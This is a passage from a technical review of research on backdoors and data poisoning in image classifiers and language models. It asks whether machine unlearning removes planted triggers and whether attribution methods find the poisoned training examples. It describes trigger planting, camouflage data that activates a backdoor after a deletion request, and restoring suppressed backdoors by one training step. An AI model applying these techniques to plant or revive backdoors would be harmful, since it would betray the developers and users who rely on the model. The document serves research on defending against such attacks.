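The attacks on the image classifier make small changes to training photographs but keep the correct labels. A targeted attack makes the network misclassify particular, unaltered test photographs. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on test photographs in general. A Gaussian attack adds random noise that hardly affects accuracy but leaves a statistical trace in the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues also used the Gaussian attack on the reviews.

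### Results for each kind of poison

No algorithm removed all four kinds of poison. The trigger test covered six of the eight algorithms (all except SCRUB and SSD), and none of the six removed the backdoor from GPT-2.

Success against one kind of poison did not predict success against another. In GPT-2, EUk and noisy gradient descent reduced the trace of Gaussian noise but failed against the trigger. The two tests also differed in output, because GPT-2 had an extra layer that chose between two labels in the Gaussian test but wrote its answer as text in the trigger test. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that EUk failed there because resetting the last layers badly damages the model's ability to write. Gradient ascent worked fairly well against Gaussian and targeted poison in the image classifier, but not in GPT-2.

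For indiscriminate poison, the measure of success is accuracy on clean test photographs, which should return to the level of a retrained network. These are the results after ten epochs of unlearning:

| Network | 750 poisoned photographs | 1,250 poisoned photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.67% | 69.62% |
| Gradient descent | 87.71% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 84.15% |
| CFk | 71.20% | 63.80% |
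| EUk | 49.90% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Gradient descent recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy, although it typically failed against targeted and Gaussian poison. SCRUB recovered between half and three quarters, so the paper's claim that it "completely fails" against indiscriminate poison is too strong. The other four algorithms in the table left the network less accurate than it was after poisoning.

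More compute helped only some algorithms. Noisy gradient descent generally removed more of the poison when it ran longer, but this lowered the language model's test accuracy by about 10%. Extra steps did not improve EUk's results.

### What membership inference missed

Researchers often judge unlearning by membership inference. They conclude that the algorithm worked if a test based on the model's loss can no longer distinguish the deleted examples from examples that were never in the training set. Most of the eight algorithms did well by this measure, but the Gaussian test showed that none had fully removed the influence of the poisoned examples.

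To run the Gaussian test, the tester adds random noise ξ to an input x before training and keeps a record of it. Each value in ξ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. After training, the tester takes the original x without the noise and calculates g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It describes how the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. The score measures how well this gradient lines up with the recorded noise:

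score = (g · ξ) / (ε × length of g)

If the model never trained on the noisy copy, g and ξ are independent, and the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model did train on it, the distribution has about the same spread but a mean μ above 0. Perfect unlearning would bring μ back to 0.

The advantage of this score is that the tester knows how it behaves in a model without the poison. The loss on an ordinary photograph depends heavily on how easy it is to classify, so a low loss is weak evidence that the model was trained on it. Stronger forms of membership inference correct for this by training hundreds of comparison models, while the Gaussian test needs only one training run.

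Suppose, for illustration, that μ is 0.3. About 2.1% of scores from the poisoned model would exceed 2.33, compared with 1% from an unaffected one, so the score for a single photograph is very weak evidence. But if the scores are independent, the average of 750 of them has a standard error of 1/√750, or about 0.04, which puts an average of 0.3 around eight standard errors above zero. The real signal per example seems to be weak too, since Pawelczyk and colleagues plot the share of poisoned examples detected, at a false positive rate of 1%, on a scale that ends at 3%. The score is therefore much better at showing that an algorithm left traces of a whole set than at identifying individual examples.

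This comparison used the basic membership test, which applies a single threshold to the loss. A stronger test might have caught some of the same failures, but with much more computation.

### Two proposed causes

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples shift a model further than ordinary ones do, so a short run of unlearning can't fully reverse the shift. They tested this with logistic regression on features from a ResNet-18, because it has a single best solution and the shift is easy to measure. Removing targeted or indiscriminate poison changed the solution much more than removing random clean photographs did. In the full network, however, gradient descent undid most of the damage from indiscriminate poison, so a large shift doesn't always prevent recovery.

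Their other explanation is that poisoned examples move the parameters in a direction that clean data hardly affects, so more training on clean data won't move them back. In a linear regression experiment, the updates from clean data were nearly at right angles to the change needed to remove the poison. In the simplified digit reader, for example, ordinary digits never change the weight from the corner pixel to "7". An algorithm that also uses the poisoned images, such as gradient ascent, can lower that weight directly.

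Both experiments used simple models instead of complete networks. In a deep network, training on clean data also changes the layers that the trigger's signal passes through, which is one reason learned triggers often fade under ordinary further training.

### When only some of the poisoned examples are known

A developer who discovers an attack may find only part of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning algorithms in this situation by giving them only some of the poisoned examples to remove. Even retraining fails, because the model still learns the trigger from the examples that the developer missed.

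In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a defender removes only some of the poisoned data. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a patch, a blended noise image or a warp, and assumed that the defender had identified a tenth of the poisoned photographs. After the defender removed those and retrained a ResNet-18 on the rest, the trigger still worked 76% to 100% of the time. Fine-tuning on the remaining data did no better. These results are consistent with Sommer and colleagues' tests of partial deletion.

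They also tried editing a single layer to remove the directions in which the network's activity differs most between the known poisoned photographs and clean ones. This cut the success rate to 1.5% for the patch, 7.8% for the blended image and 5.5% for the warp, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

After the edit, the trigger succeeds only 1.5% of the time, so for a defender who wants to get rid of the backdoor, the edit is clearly better than retraining. If the goal is to reproduce the effect of deleting the forget set, however, 1.5% is a large error, because the forget set contained only a tenth of the poison and a model retrained without that tenth still responds to the trigger. A tester with an incomplete forget set therefore has to choose between these goals before running a trigger test.

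### A backdoor that disappears while ordinary data stays

The results from GPT-2 suggest that planted data is hard to remove, but Wei and colleagues, studying federated learning, argue that planted data can be much easier to remove than ordinary data. If so, an algorithm can pass a trigger test and still fail at the deletions people request.

In one experiment, ten participants trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with the photographs divided among them. All the data for the first network was ordinary, while for the second, one participant's data contained a backdoor. That participant then left, and the other nine continued training both networks on their own data. The backdoored network quickly forgot the planted examples, but the ordinary network's accuracy on the departed participant's photographs fell only slightly.

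Successful unlearning should have lowered accuracy on the departing participant's photographs to about that of a network retrained without them. In the same setup, the original network classified 99.37% of these photographs correctly, while three retrained networks classified between 79.06% and 80.49% correctly. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy only slightly, so it left most of the participant's specific influence in place.

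Wei and colleagues explain the difference by overlap. The remaining participants have photographs similar to the ones that the network should forget, and training on them maintains its performance on both. Planted examples have labels that contradict the remaining data, which makes them easier to forget. Another of their experiments supports the part about overlap. They varied how similar the participants' data was and compared fine-tuning with retraining, measuring accuracy on the departed participant's data:

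| Similarity of the participants' data | After fine-tuning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None (one class each) | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Low | 56.41% | 41.30% |
| Moderate | 97.73% | 74.19% |
| High | 99.60% | 77.76% |

Fine-tuning matched retraining exactly when each participant had one class, but removed almost nothing when the data was highly similar. A trigger that appears in only one participant's data resembles the first row, whereas most real deletion requests probably resemble the last two.

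As an alternative to planting data, Wei and colleagues propose sorting the deleted examples into groups by how much the original model had memorised them. An example's score is the probability that the original model classifies it correctly minus the average probability for retrained models. The tester then compares the unlearned model with retrained ones on each group, which can reveal failures that don't show in an overall figure. A CIFAR-10 network unlearned with NoT, an algorithm that flips the signs of some weights, classified 91.06% of all the deleted photographs correctly, close to the retrained networks' 90.31%. On the 5% that the original network had memorised most, its accuracy was 36.40%, compared with 12.80% for the retrained networks.

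This method measures real data, but the standard is noisy because it comes from only three retrained networks, whose accuracy on the most memorised group had a standard deviation of more than nine percentage points. The 12.80% is also too low if the same three networks both select the group and set the standard. In that case, the group consists of photographs that those networks happened to get wrong, and a fourth retrained network would probably do better on them.

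### Whether the two findings conflict

Continued training on the retain set did not remove the trigger from GPT-2, but it quickly removed a backdoor from a federated image classifier. Both results can be right because the experiments differ in many ways.

The trigger in the reviews was a word, and every training review that contained it was in the forget set, so GPT-2's continued training never paired the word with a correct answer. In the federated experiment, the backdoored photographs had wrong labels, but the other nine participants supplied many correctly labelled photographs of the same kinds of object. Training on the correctly labelled photographs can strengthen the correct label until it outweighs the trigger, even if the network still detects the trigger.

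The amount of training probably differed too. GPT-2 trained for one further epoch. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned for 30 rounds of three epochs each when they tested their own unlearning method on CIFAR-10. If the backdoor experiment lasted as long, the classifier trained for up to 90 epochs, although it needed only some of them to forget the backdoor.

The result also depends on the model, even among models of the same kind. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned language models on clean film reviews, the trigger's effect nearly disappeared in one model but mostly remained in another. A single result for GPT-2 therefore can't be generalized to all language models, nor can a result for one federated ResNet-18 be generalized to all image classifiers.

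Pawelczyk and colleagues report unlearning failures, and one clear failure is enough to refute the claim that an algorithm removes the influence of whatever data it receives. Wei and colleagues warn against relying on a successful test. Backdoor data shares little with the rest of the training set, so an algorithm that removes a backdoor may still fail to remove the influence of photographs that closely resemble those of other people.

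Tests on planted data could also underestimate how well an algorithm unlearns ordinary examples if, as Pawelczyk and colleagues propose, poison shifts a model in directions that clean data doesn't affect. A developer who wants to know how the algorithm handles ordinary deletion requests should also test it on ordinary examples and compare the results with several models retrained without them.

### Backdoors that appear after a deletion

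In the tests described so far, the trigger works before unlearning and should stop working afterwards. An attacker can arrange the opposite by supplying two sets of training data. One set trains the model to link the trigger to the target label, and the other, called camouflage, trains it to ignore the trigger. The trigger rarely works on a model trained on both sets. The attacker then asks the company to delete some of the camouflage, and the backdoor becomes active once the model unlearns it.

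Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, built a version in which every example keeps its correct label and the attacker requests the deletion only of data that they supplied. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, used another 3% as camouflage, and requested the deletion of 250 camouflage photographs, about a sixth of the total. These are the results for three unlearning algorithms:

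| Algorithm | Trigger success before | Trigger success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 8.91% | 89.01% | 91.39% | 90.82% |
| PUMA | 13.74% | 86.99% | 93.38% | 80.77% |
| First-order | 12.67% | 87.87% | 93.35% | 83.24% |

PUMA and the first-order method are approximate, and both damaged the network. Deleting the same number of clean photographs caused similar damage, so Zhao and colleagues don't attribute the change in the trigger success rate to general damage.

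SISA is the most informative case. It splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To delete an example, it retrains only the model whose part contained the example. This removes the example's influence exactly, and the trigger success rate still rose by 80 percentage points. The deleted photographs had a negative influence on the triggered response:

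influence = 8.91% − 89.01% = −80.10 percentage points

A higher trigger success rate after unlearning therefore does not prove that the algorithm failed. In this case, correct deletion should raise the rate, and a rate that stayed near 9% would suggest that the camouflage still had an effect. A tester who compared only the rates before and after unlearning would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases. Comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the camouflage gives the right answer, because the retrained model should also have an active backdoor.

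Earlier attacks used related methods. UBA-Inf, from 2024, uses influence functions to design camouflage for an existing backdoor. UNCLEAN, from 2025, starts with a weak backdoor and strengthens it by making the model forget the clean originals of the poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues also found that clean examples can change how strongly a model responds to a trigger, but in their experiments adding clean data strengthened the response.

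This could also affect an honest test on a shared model. If other people's data suppresses a company's planted trigger, deleting that data could raise the trigger success rate even if the planted examples stay the same. To avoid this, the tester can handle the planted forget set separately from other deletion requests, or retrain the comparison model on data that excludes everything deleted.

### Whether outputs can establish forgetting

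A trigger success rate describes a model's answers. Two papers from 2026 argue that researchers are too quick to treat a change in answers as evidence of forgetting, though the papers disagree about what evidence would be enough.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, focus on language models. They want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, so that the result is close to a retrained model:

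distance between (unlearned models) and (retrained models) ≤ τ

Training is random, so the distance is between two distributions of possible models, and τ is the largest distance that the researcher will accept. Teaching a model to refuse certain questions is a different goal from unlearning, which they would call suppression or alignment.

They object to benchmarks that count a model as having forgotten something when it no longer gives the expected answer. A model that refuses every question about a subject gets a perfect score, but a retrained model might answer some of those questions from other sources. In one example, a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove them. If the model stops reproducing the solutions but keeps the general skill it gained from them, their influence remains. To tell whether the skill came from those solutions,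 the developer has to check whether a retrained model has it too.

Yoon and colleagues allow researchers to measure the distance in behaviour as well as in parameters, so a model that answers like a retrained one could meet their definition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that even a perfect match in outputs is not enough, and prove it by construction. They start with a model whose outputs pass every test, such as a retrained one. They then add all the original model's hidden features to its hidden layer and connect them to the output with weights of zero. The outputs stay the same for every input, but anyone who can read the hidden layer can recover the old features.

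The proof also covers the Gaussian score. That score depends on how the loss changes with the input, so two models with identical outputs everywhere get identical scores.

Ordinary unlearning methods can produce a similar model unintentionally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 14 methods to make small networks forget the digit 3. Almost every method cut accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, including one that just deleted the output for "3" and left the hidden layers unchanged. To see what remained, they trained simple classifiers on the hidden features and compared the results with those for five networks retrained without 3s. The retrained networks are the right target, rather than zero accuracy, because even a network that never saw a 3 has features that help to distinguish 3s from other digits. None of the approximate methods matched the retrained networks on every measure. Some retained more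 information about 3s than the retrained networks had, and others retained less.

They found the same gap with the backdoors they had suppressed by editing only the last layer. One training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned photographs brought the trigger success rate back to 97% for the patch, 100% for the blended image and 76% for the warp. The rate in a clean network stayed at 1% to 2% after the same step, so the trigger's signal had survived in the layers before the edited one.

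This is strong evidence that a low success rate can hide a backdoor, but weaker evidence about unlearning. The forget set contained only a tenth of the poison, so a network retrained without that set would have the trigger in its hidden layers too. The test also needs a clean network for comparison. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a new output layer on the features of a clean network, which had never been trained on the trigger, the layer responded to the blended trigger 58% of the time.

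Hidden traces of a backdoor can matter when the model is trained further. Someone who downloads the model might restore the backdoor in one step of training, and the company might restore it by accident if its data still contains some of the poisoned examples. Traces that never affect the model's answers are no use to someone who can only send questions to a fixed model.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that deletion can be proved only from the way a model is computed, much as Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022. They built classifiers from fixed features and exact formulas, in which the training data enters mainly through sums. To delete an example, they subtract its contribution from those sums and recheck the few decisions that could change. The result matched full retraining for all 2,400 deletion requests they tried. However, the classifier got only 49% of CIFAR-10 photographs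 right with entirely hand-designed features. It reached 98% with features from a large pretrained network, but the proof then doesn't cover the data used to train that network.

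## Using triggers to test methods of tracing behaviour to training data

An unlearning algorithm starts with a list of examples to remove. Data attribution has to produce such a list by ranking the training examples.

The ranking is hard to check because nobody knows which examples are responsible for an ordinary answer, and retraining without each example in turn is impractical. Researchers can instead retrain on random groups of examples. In *DAUNCE*, Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 2,000 random halves of CIFAR-10 and checked how well attribution scores predicted the differences between the networks. In one comparison, their own method had a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 is perfect. This average gives little indication of whether the top of any particular list is right.

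Whoever plants a trigger knows which training examples caused the response, and can check whether an attribution method finds those examples. A tester can give the digit reader a 3 with a bright corner, have the method rank the training examples, and count how many of the 600 poisoned ones are near the top.

### Three ways to score a training example

Influence functions estimate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more and training then settled at a new minimum. The score is

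influence score = g_test · H⁻¹ g_train

Here g_test is the gradient of the loss on the answer being explained, and g_train is the gradient of the loss on the training example. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the total training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the training example's gradient into a change in the parameters. A positive score means that more weight on the example would make the answer more likely, though some papers add a minus sign, which reverses this meaning. For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. Two common methods are EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix, and TRAK, which compresses the gradients by random projection.

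Gradient similarity uses g_test · g_train, without the Hessian. The score is positive if a small training step on the example would make the answer more likely. TracIn adds up this score over several checkpoints from training. LESS adjusts the training gradients for the optimiser and compares only the gradients' directions, so that large gradients don't dominate.

Representation similarity compares the network's internal activity h on the two inputs, usually in a late layer:

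similarity = (h_test · h_train) / (length of h_test × length of h_train)

This score ignores the training example's label. Two inputs that the network represents in the same way get a score of 1, even if one trained the model to show the behaviour and the other trained it not to.

### Ranking five images by hand

An example shows how the scores can differ. Suppose the simplified digit reader has only two input features, one for the shape of a 3 and one for a bright corner. The query is a 3 with a bright corner, and the tester asks why the network's score for "7" is high.

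Likeness is the number of features that a training image shares with the query. Gradient similarity is this number multiplied by (t − p), the factor that determined how each example changed the corner pixel's weight. As before, t is 1 for an image labelled "7" and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the trained network gives to "7".

| Training image | Label | Features shared | p | Gradient score |
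|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3, bright corner | "7" (poisoned) | 2 | 0.6 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| B: 5, bright corner | "7" (poisoned) | 1 | 0.9 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |
| C: 3, dark corner | "3" | 1 | 0.1 | 1 × (−0.1) = −0.1 |
| D: 7, dark corner | "7" | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| E: 3, bright corner | "3" | 2 | 0.6 | 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2 |

Ranking the images by gradient score gives the order A, B, D, C, E. Precision is the share of the listed images that are poisoned, and recall is the share of the poisoned images that are on the list. The poisoned images are A and B, so a list of the top two has 100% precision and 100% recall. Ranking by likeness to the query puts A and E first, which lowers both figures to 50%, because E looks exactly like the query but was used to train the network to answer "3".

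B is poisoned, but its gradient score is small because the network already fits it well. This can be a serious problem for scores calculated at the end of training, since networks usually fit poisoned examples early and closely.

### Finding poisoned photographs

In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (April 2026), Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek tested several methods on a ResNet-9 network trained on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 1% of the training photographs, 50 from each class. They gave each class its own trigger, a random black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner, and labelled its poisoned photographs as the next class. For example, they labelled cats with the cat pattern "deer". The triggers worked almost every time, and accuracy on clean photographs did not change.

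When the query is a photograph of a cat with the trigger, a tracing method should find the 50 poisoned cats. Tailor and colleagues measured recall among the 50 highest-ranked photographs, averaged over 100 queries. They also calculated the mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on the position of the first poisoned cat in each ranking. If it is in fourth place, the reciprocal rank is 1/4.

Their own method, InfoLoss, scores a group of training examples by how much less certain the model's output would be without them. It avoids retraining by approximating the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction. The score is

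information loss = ½ × ln(variance without the group / variance with it)

If removing a group doubles the variance, the information loss is ½ × ln 2, or about 0.35. The method adds examples to the group one at a time, taking into account those already chosen.

| Method | Recall in the top 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| InfoLoss | 100.0% | 0.999 |
| Representation similarity | 98.5% | 1.000 |
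| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 5.8% | 0.504 |
| Gradient similarity | 1.0% | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.9% | 0.189 |
| Random order | 1.1% | 0.045 |

The three methods based on loss gradients found hardly any of the poisoned photographs, although they ranked at least one near the top more often than a random ordering would. The close fit that gave image B its low score may be one reason they found so few.

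The test was probably easier than it sounds. A random 50 photographs from the whole training set would include about 0.1% of the relevant poisoned ones, but the first 50 in the test's random order included 1.1%. This fits a search among about 5,000 photographs, the size of one class. Tailor and colleagues restricted the candidates to one class in a related experiment. If they used the target label's class here too, the clean candidates for a triggered cat were all deer, and a method could have found the poisoned examples by looking for cats.

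### Instructions and closed models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, ran a similar test on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 instruction-answer pairs. They poisoned 5% of the pairs by putting "TY" at the start of the instruction and changing the sentiment of the answer. The trigger worked at least 99.2% of the time in the poisoned models and never in models trained on clean data.

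Their method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), builds a signature for each example from two parts. One is the model's internal activity h at the last word of the prompt, and the other is the gradient r of the loss with respect to the internal activity at the first word of the answer. Roughly, h describes the input and r describes how the model's activity should change to produce the answer. The score is the cosine similarity of two signatures:

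score = cos([h_train, r_train], [h_test, r_test])

RepT's 250 highest-ranked examples were at least 99.7% poisoned in all three models, and there were 250 to find. None of the six other methods did well. The same study also tested two other kinds of bad data. One was a set of 250 answers to harmful requests among 5,000 examples, and the other was a set of 100 false statements among 1,000, which gave the symbol for silver as Na. These are the shares of correct examples in the top ten for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B:

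| Method | Backdoor | Harmful answers | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 100% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| LESS | 24.2% | 97.8% | 55.1% |
| TracIn with normalisation | 15.6% | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| Influence functions | 2.3% | 3.5% | 97.5% |
| Expected by chance | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Methods that failed on the backdoor could still do well on other tests. The researchers attribute this to how closely the poisoned instructions resemble the clean ones. A poisoned instruction is an ordinary request with two extra letters, whereas harmful requests and statements about silver differ from the rest of the data in subject. The researchers also found that shorter answers tend to have larger gradients, which can raise their ranking regardless of content.

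RepT was also faster than influence functions, taking 0.37 hours rather than 20 on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with a small set of added weights. When the fine-tuning changed all the parameters, RepT still took less than half an hour, while LESS took 140 hours and influence functions ran out of memory.

All these methods need the model's internals. Pan and colleagues designed Daunce to work without them. It makes many slightly different versions of a model, by training each on a random part of the data, and records each version's loss on the query and on every training example. The score is the covariance of the two losses:

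score = sum over K versions of (query loss − its mean) × (example loss − its mean) / (K − 1)

Suppose three versions of a model have losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a triggered query. A poisoned example with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 scores (0.16 + 0 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.16. A clean example with losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 scores 0. Versions that learned the trigger poorly have higher losses on both triggered texts, so the two losses rise and fall together. In practice, Pan and colleagues use the correlation, which also divides by how much each loss varies.

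They applied this to three of OpenAI's closed models, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 of which contained the word "BlackMagic" and had a refusal as the answer. They then made 50 versions of each model, either by further fine-tuning through OpenAI's service or, under stricter limits on access, by searching for prompts that changed the model's behaviour.

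For triggered queries, the top-ranked training examples shown consistently include poisoned ones. But the published results for these models are only sample queries, with no precision or recall. Since a tenth of the training examples were poisoned, even a random list of ten would include at least one poisoned example 65% of the time. The experiment shows that attribution can be run on a closed model, but gives little idea of how accurate it is.

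### Starting from one wrong answer

A developer may have only a single mistake to work from, such as one stop sign that the model labelled as a speed-limit sign. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, use this one affected test image to search for the poisoned training examples. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate every training image's influence score for the wrong answer, using EK-FAC.
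2. Blur, rotate or recolour the affected image, pair it with a random label, and calculate the scores again. Repeat this with several different alterations.
3. Flag the training images whose scores fall by more than a set amount in nearly all the repetitions.

The poisoned examples support one particular label for the triggered image, so their scores drop when that label is changed. The scores of clean images don't change in a consistent direction, and repeating the test removes many of the clean images whose scores drop by chance.

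On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned photographs and a BadNets patch, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Δ-Influence | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| EK-FAC alone | 2.8% | 67.1% |
| TRAK | 1.9% | 93.6% |
| Activation clustering | 2.2% | 94.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 3.6% | 88.3% |

Δ-Influence flagged about 2,800 photographs, with a recall of 99.1% and a precision of 17.6%, so about 2,300 of them were clean. EK-FAC alone flagged about 12,000, nearly a quarter of the training set, and still missed a third of the poisoned photographs. Δ-Influence needs to change both the label and the image, since changing only the label gave a precision of 4.0% and changing only the image lowered recall to 68.9%.

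Having more affected test images improves precision. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, precision rose from 49.0% with one image to 67.2% with ten.

A search for poisoned training images is less reliable when it starts from a known poisoned image than when it starts from a wrong answer. Li and colleagues started from a poisoned image in tests with Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes a network misclassify a chosen photograph without any trigger. On CIFAR-10, the search found 8.4% of the other poisoned images, and the attack still worked after they retrained the network without the flagged images. On CIFAR-100, the search found 84.0%, and the attack failed after retraining. They argue that poisoned examples depend on each other less than the wrong answer depends on all of them together.

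### When likeness is enough

In Tailor and colleagues' test, representation similarity found 98.5% of the poisoned photographs without using their labels. This required only that the network represent triggered photographs of the same class similarly. A method can therefore score nearly perfectly on this test without measuring what any example taught the model.

InfoLoss has the same limitation. For a given trained network, its score depends on the training images but not their labels. If the training set had contained two identical photographs of a cat with the trigger, one labelled "deer" and the other "cat", both would have received the same score, like images A and E in the example above. None of the clean photographs had the trigger, so the test couldn't reveal this limitation. RepT's signature does include information about the answer, but its test also lacked clean instructions starting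 with "TY", so recognising the trigger would have been enough to succeed in that test too.

Tailor and colleagues also tested whether the training examples each method listed affect the model. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs, they removed the highest-ranked training images of the same class, retrained the network, and checked whether it now misclassified the photograph. TRAK did almost as well as their own methods on this test, although it had found hardly any of the poisoned photographs. How well a method finds planted examples therefore doesn't predict how well it finds the examples behind ordinary answers.

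The list of poisoned examples may also be a poor guide to which examples matter, because some of them may have little effect. In the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence flagged only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack. Removing the other 80.6% of the poisoned images instead left it fully effective. Li and colleagues conclude that the flagged poisoned images account for nearly all of the effect.

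The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the first removal, with a precision of 3.3%, also took out about 2,800 clean images, while the second took out none. Some of those clean images may have contributed to the misclassification. Each attack also targets a single photograph, so the success rates of 0% and 100% come from very few cases. Still, the second result is clear evidence that a long list of poisoned examples can miss the ones that matter, even though a recall of 80.6% would look good in a retrieval test.

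Clean examples can matter too. Clarke and colleagues added clean digits that strengthened a network's response to a patch. If an attribution method ranked those digits highly, a retrieval test would count each one as an error, even if the ranking was right.

If people are paid for data according to attribution scores, they have a reason to raise their scores without contributing more. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that one participant in shared training could substantially inflate its score by adding synthetic data, while the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

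### A trigger that works only in context

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, a study from September 2026, built a test in which recognising the trigger isn't enough. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with explanations and multiple-choice answers. Each question began with a line that assigned it to a "Review Set" or a "Practice Set". The trigger was a note saying that a "calibration protocol" was active. The training set had three parts:

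- 500 poisoned examples with the trigger in a Review Set question and a wrong answer.
- 500 harmless examples with the trigger in a Practice Set question and the correct answer.
- 4,000 clean examples without the trigger, half from each set.

The model learned the condition, giving the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of triggered Review Set questions while still answering about 95% of triggered Practice Set questions correctly. For those wrong answers, a good attribution method should list the poisoned examples but not the harmless ones with the same trigger.

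Every method also needs a number to stand for the behaviour it is meant to explain. The researchers tried four:

- the loss averaged over the whole response
- the loss on the explanation alone
- the model's score for the planted answer
- the lead of that score over the next-best answer

They summarised each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 for a random one here. Then they removed the 500 highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and measured the trigger success rate again. These are averages over three runs:

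| Ranking | AUPRC | Poisoned, top 500 | Harmless triggered, top 500 | Trigger success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, planted answer's score | 0.872 | 84.3% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, planted answer's lead | 0.782 | 74.7% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, whole response | 0.481 | 50.3% | 2.9% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, explanation | 0.104 | 11.3% | 11.8% | 79.5% |
| Representation similarity | 0.492 | 48.7% | 21.2% | 56.8% |
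| Random | 0.105 | 10.5% | 10.2% | 80.9% |
| Removing all the poison | – | 100% | 0% | 5.0% |

The first four rows use the same model, data and attribution method. Only the measured behaviour differs, and the ranking goes from nearly perfect to no better than chance. The explanations in the poisoned examples were correct, so the loss on them is a poor measure of the backdoor. Averaging over the whole response mixes the one wrong answer with many ordinary words.

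Representation similarity found almost half of the poisoned examples, but it also listed twice as many harmless examples containing the trigger as random selection would, which is the error the earlier tests couldn't detect.

Some methods did poorly whichever behaviour was measured. Gradient similarity at the end of training reached at most 0.221 for any of the four behaviours, and TRAK and LESS did no better. TracIn may do better because it uses copies of the model from earlier in training, before the model fits the poisoned examples closely. The results also depend on the model. With the planted answer's score, TracIn reached 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B but 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the trigger worked only 49.0% of the time. Representation similarity did better on Llama, at 0.626.

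### Asking about the right answer

The results depend on the query as much as on the method. When Li and colleagues kept the triggered questions but asked TracIn to explain the correct answer's score, the AUPRC fell from 0.872 to 0.061, which is worse than chance. The poisoned examples lower the correct answer's score, so they rank towards the bottom of the list, much as image E did when the question was about "7". When the query was the wrong answer's score on questions without a trigger, the AUPRC was 0.308.

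The best quantity to measure depends on the fault in the training data. In another experiment, some training examples had wrong answers and others had explanations copied from unrelated questions. Methods that measured the answer's score or lead found the wrong answers well, with AUPRCs from 0.64 to 0.94, while those that measured the loss on the explanation reached at most 0.13. For the mismatched explanations, gradient similarity reached an AUPRC of 0.596 with the explanation loss but only 0.242 with the answer's lead.

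In the same experiment, representation similarity alone scored 0.100 on the wrong answers. The score rose to 0.984 when the researchers combined it with two signals, one for how each training example pushes the model's output and one for which output the query is about. Adding only one of these signals was not enough. In the digit example, the factor (t − p) captures how each training example pushes the output.

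Methods would disagree somewhat even if every calculation were perfect. Li and colleagues used a simple classifier of clothing images for which they could accurately calculate the effects of training examples. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings by the effect of a single training step and by the influence-function response had a τ of 0.04. Using the score for a label instead of the loss gave 0.41. Because these methods measure different things, a low score against the poisoned examples doesn't by itself show that a method miscalculated.

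### What retraining adds

Removing the listed examples and retraining tests their effect directly, but it can miss differences in quality between lists. TracIn's two best lists left about 78 and 126 of the 500 poisoned examples in the training data, and in both cases the trigger success rate fell to about the level reached by removing all 500. This was probably because too few poisoned examples remained in either case for the model to learn the backdoor.

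With about half of the poison left, the results varied widely. Removing the examples ranked highest by representation similarity left an average success rate of 56.8%, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points over three runs. That spread suggests the backdoor nearly disappeared in some runs and survived almost intact in others. A small difference between two lists of examples to remove could therefore lead to a large difference in success rate after retraining, or none.

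LESS, using the loss on the whole response, listed only 11.3% of the poisoned examples, about as many as a random choice would. Yet after the listed examples were removed and the model retrained, the trigger success rate averaged 62.0%, lower than expected with so much of the poison left in. The removed examples may have included clean ones that helped the model learn the backdoor, but chance is at least as likely an explanation, since there were only three runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points.

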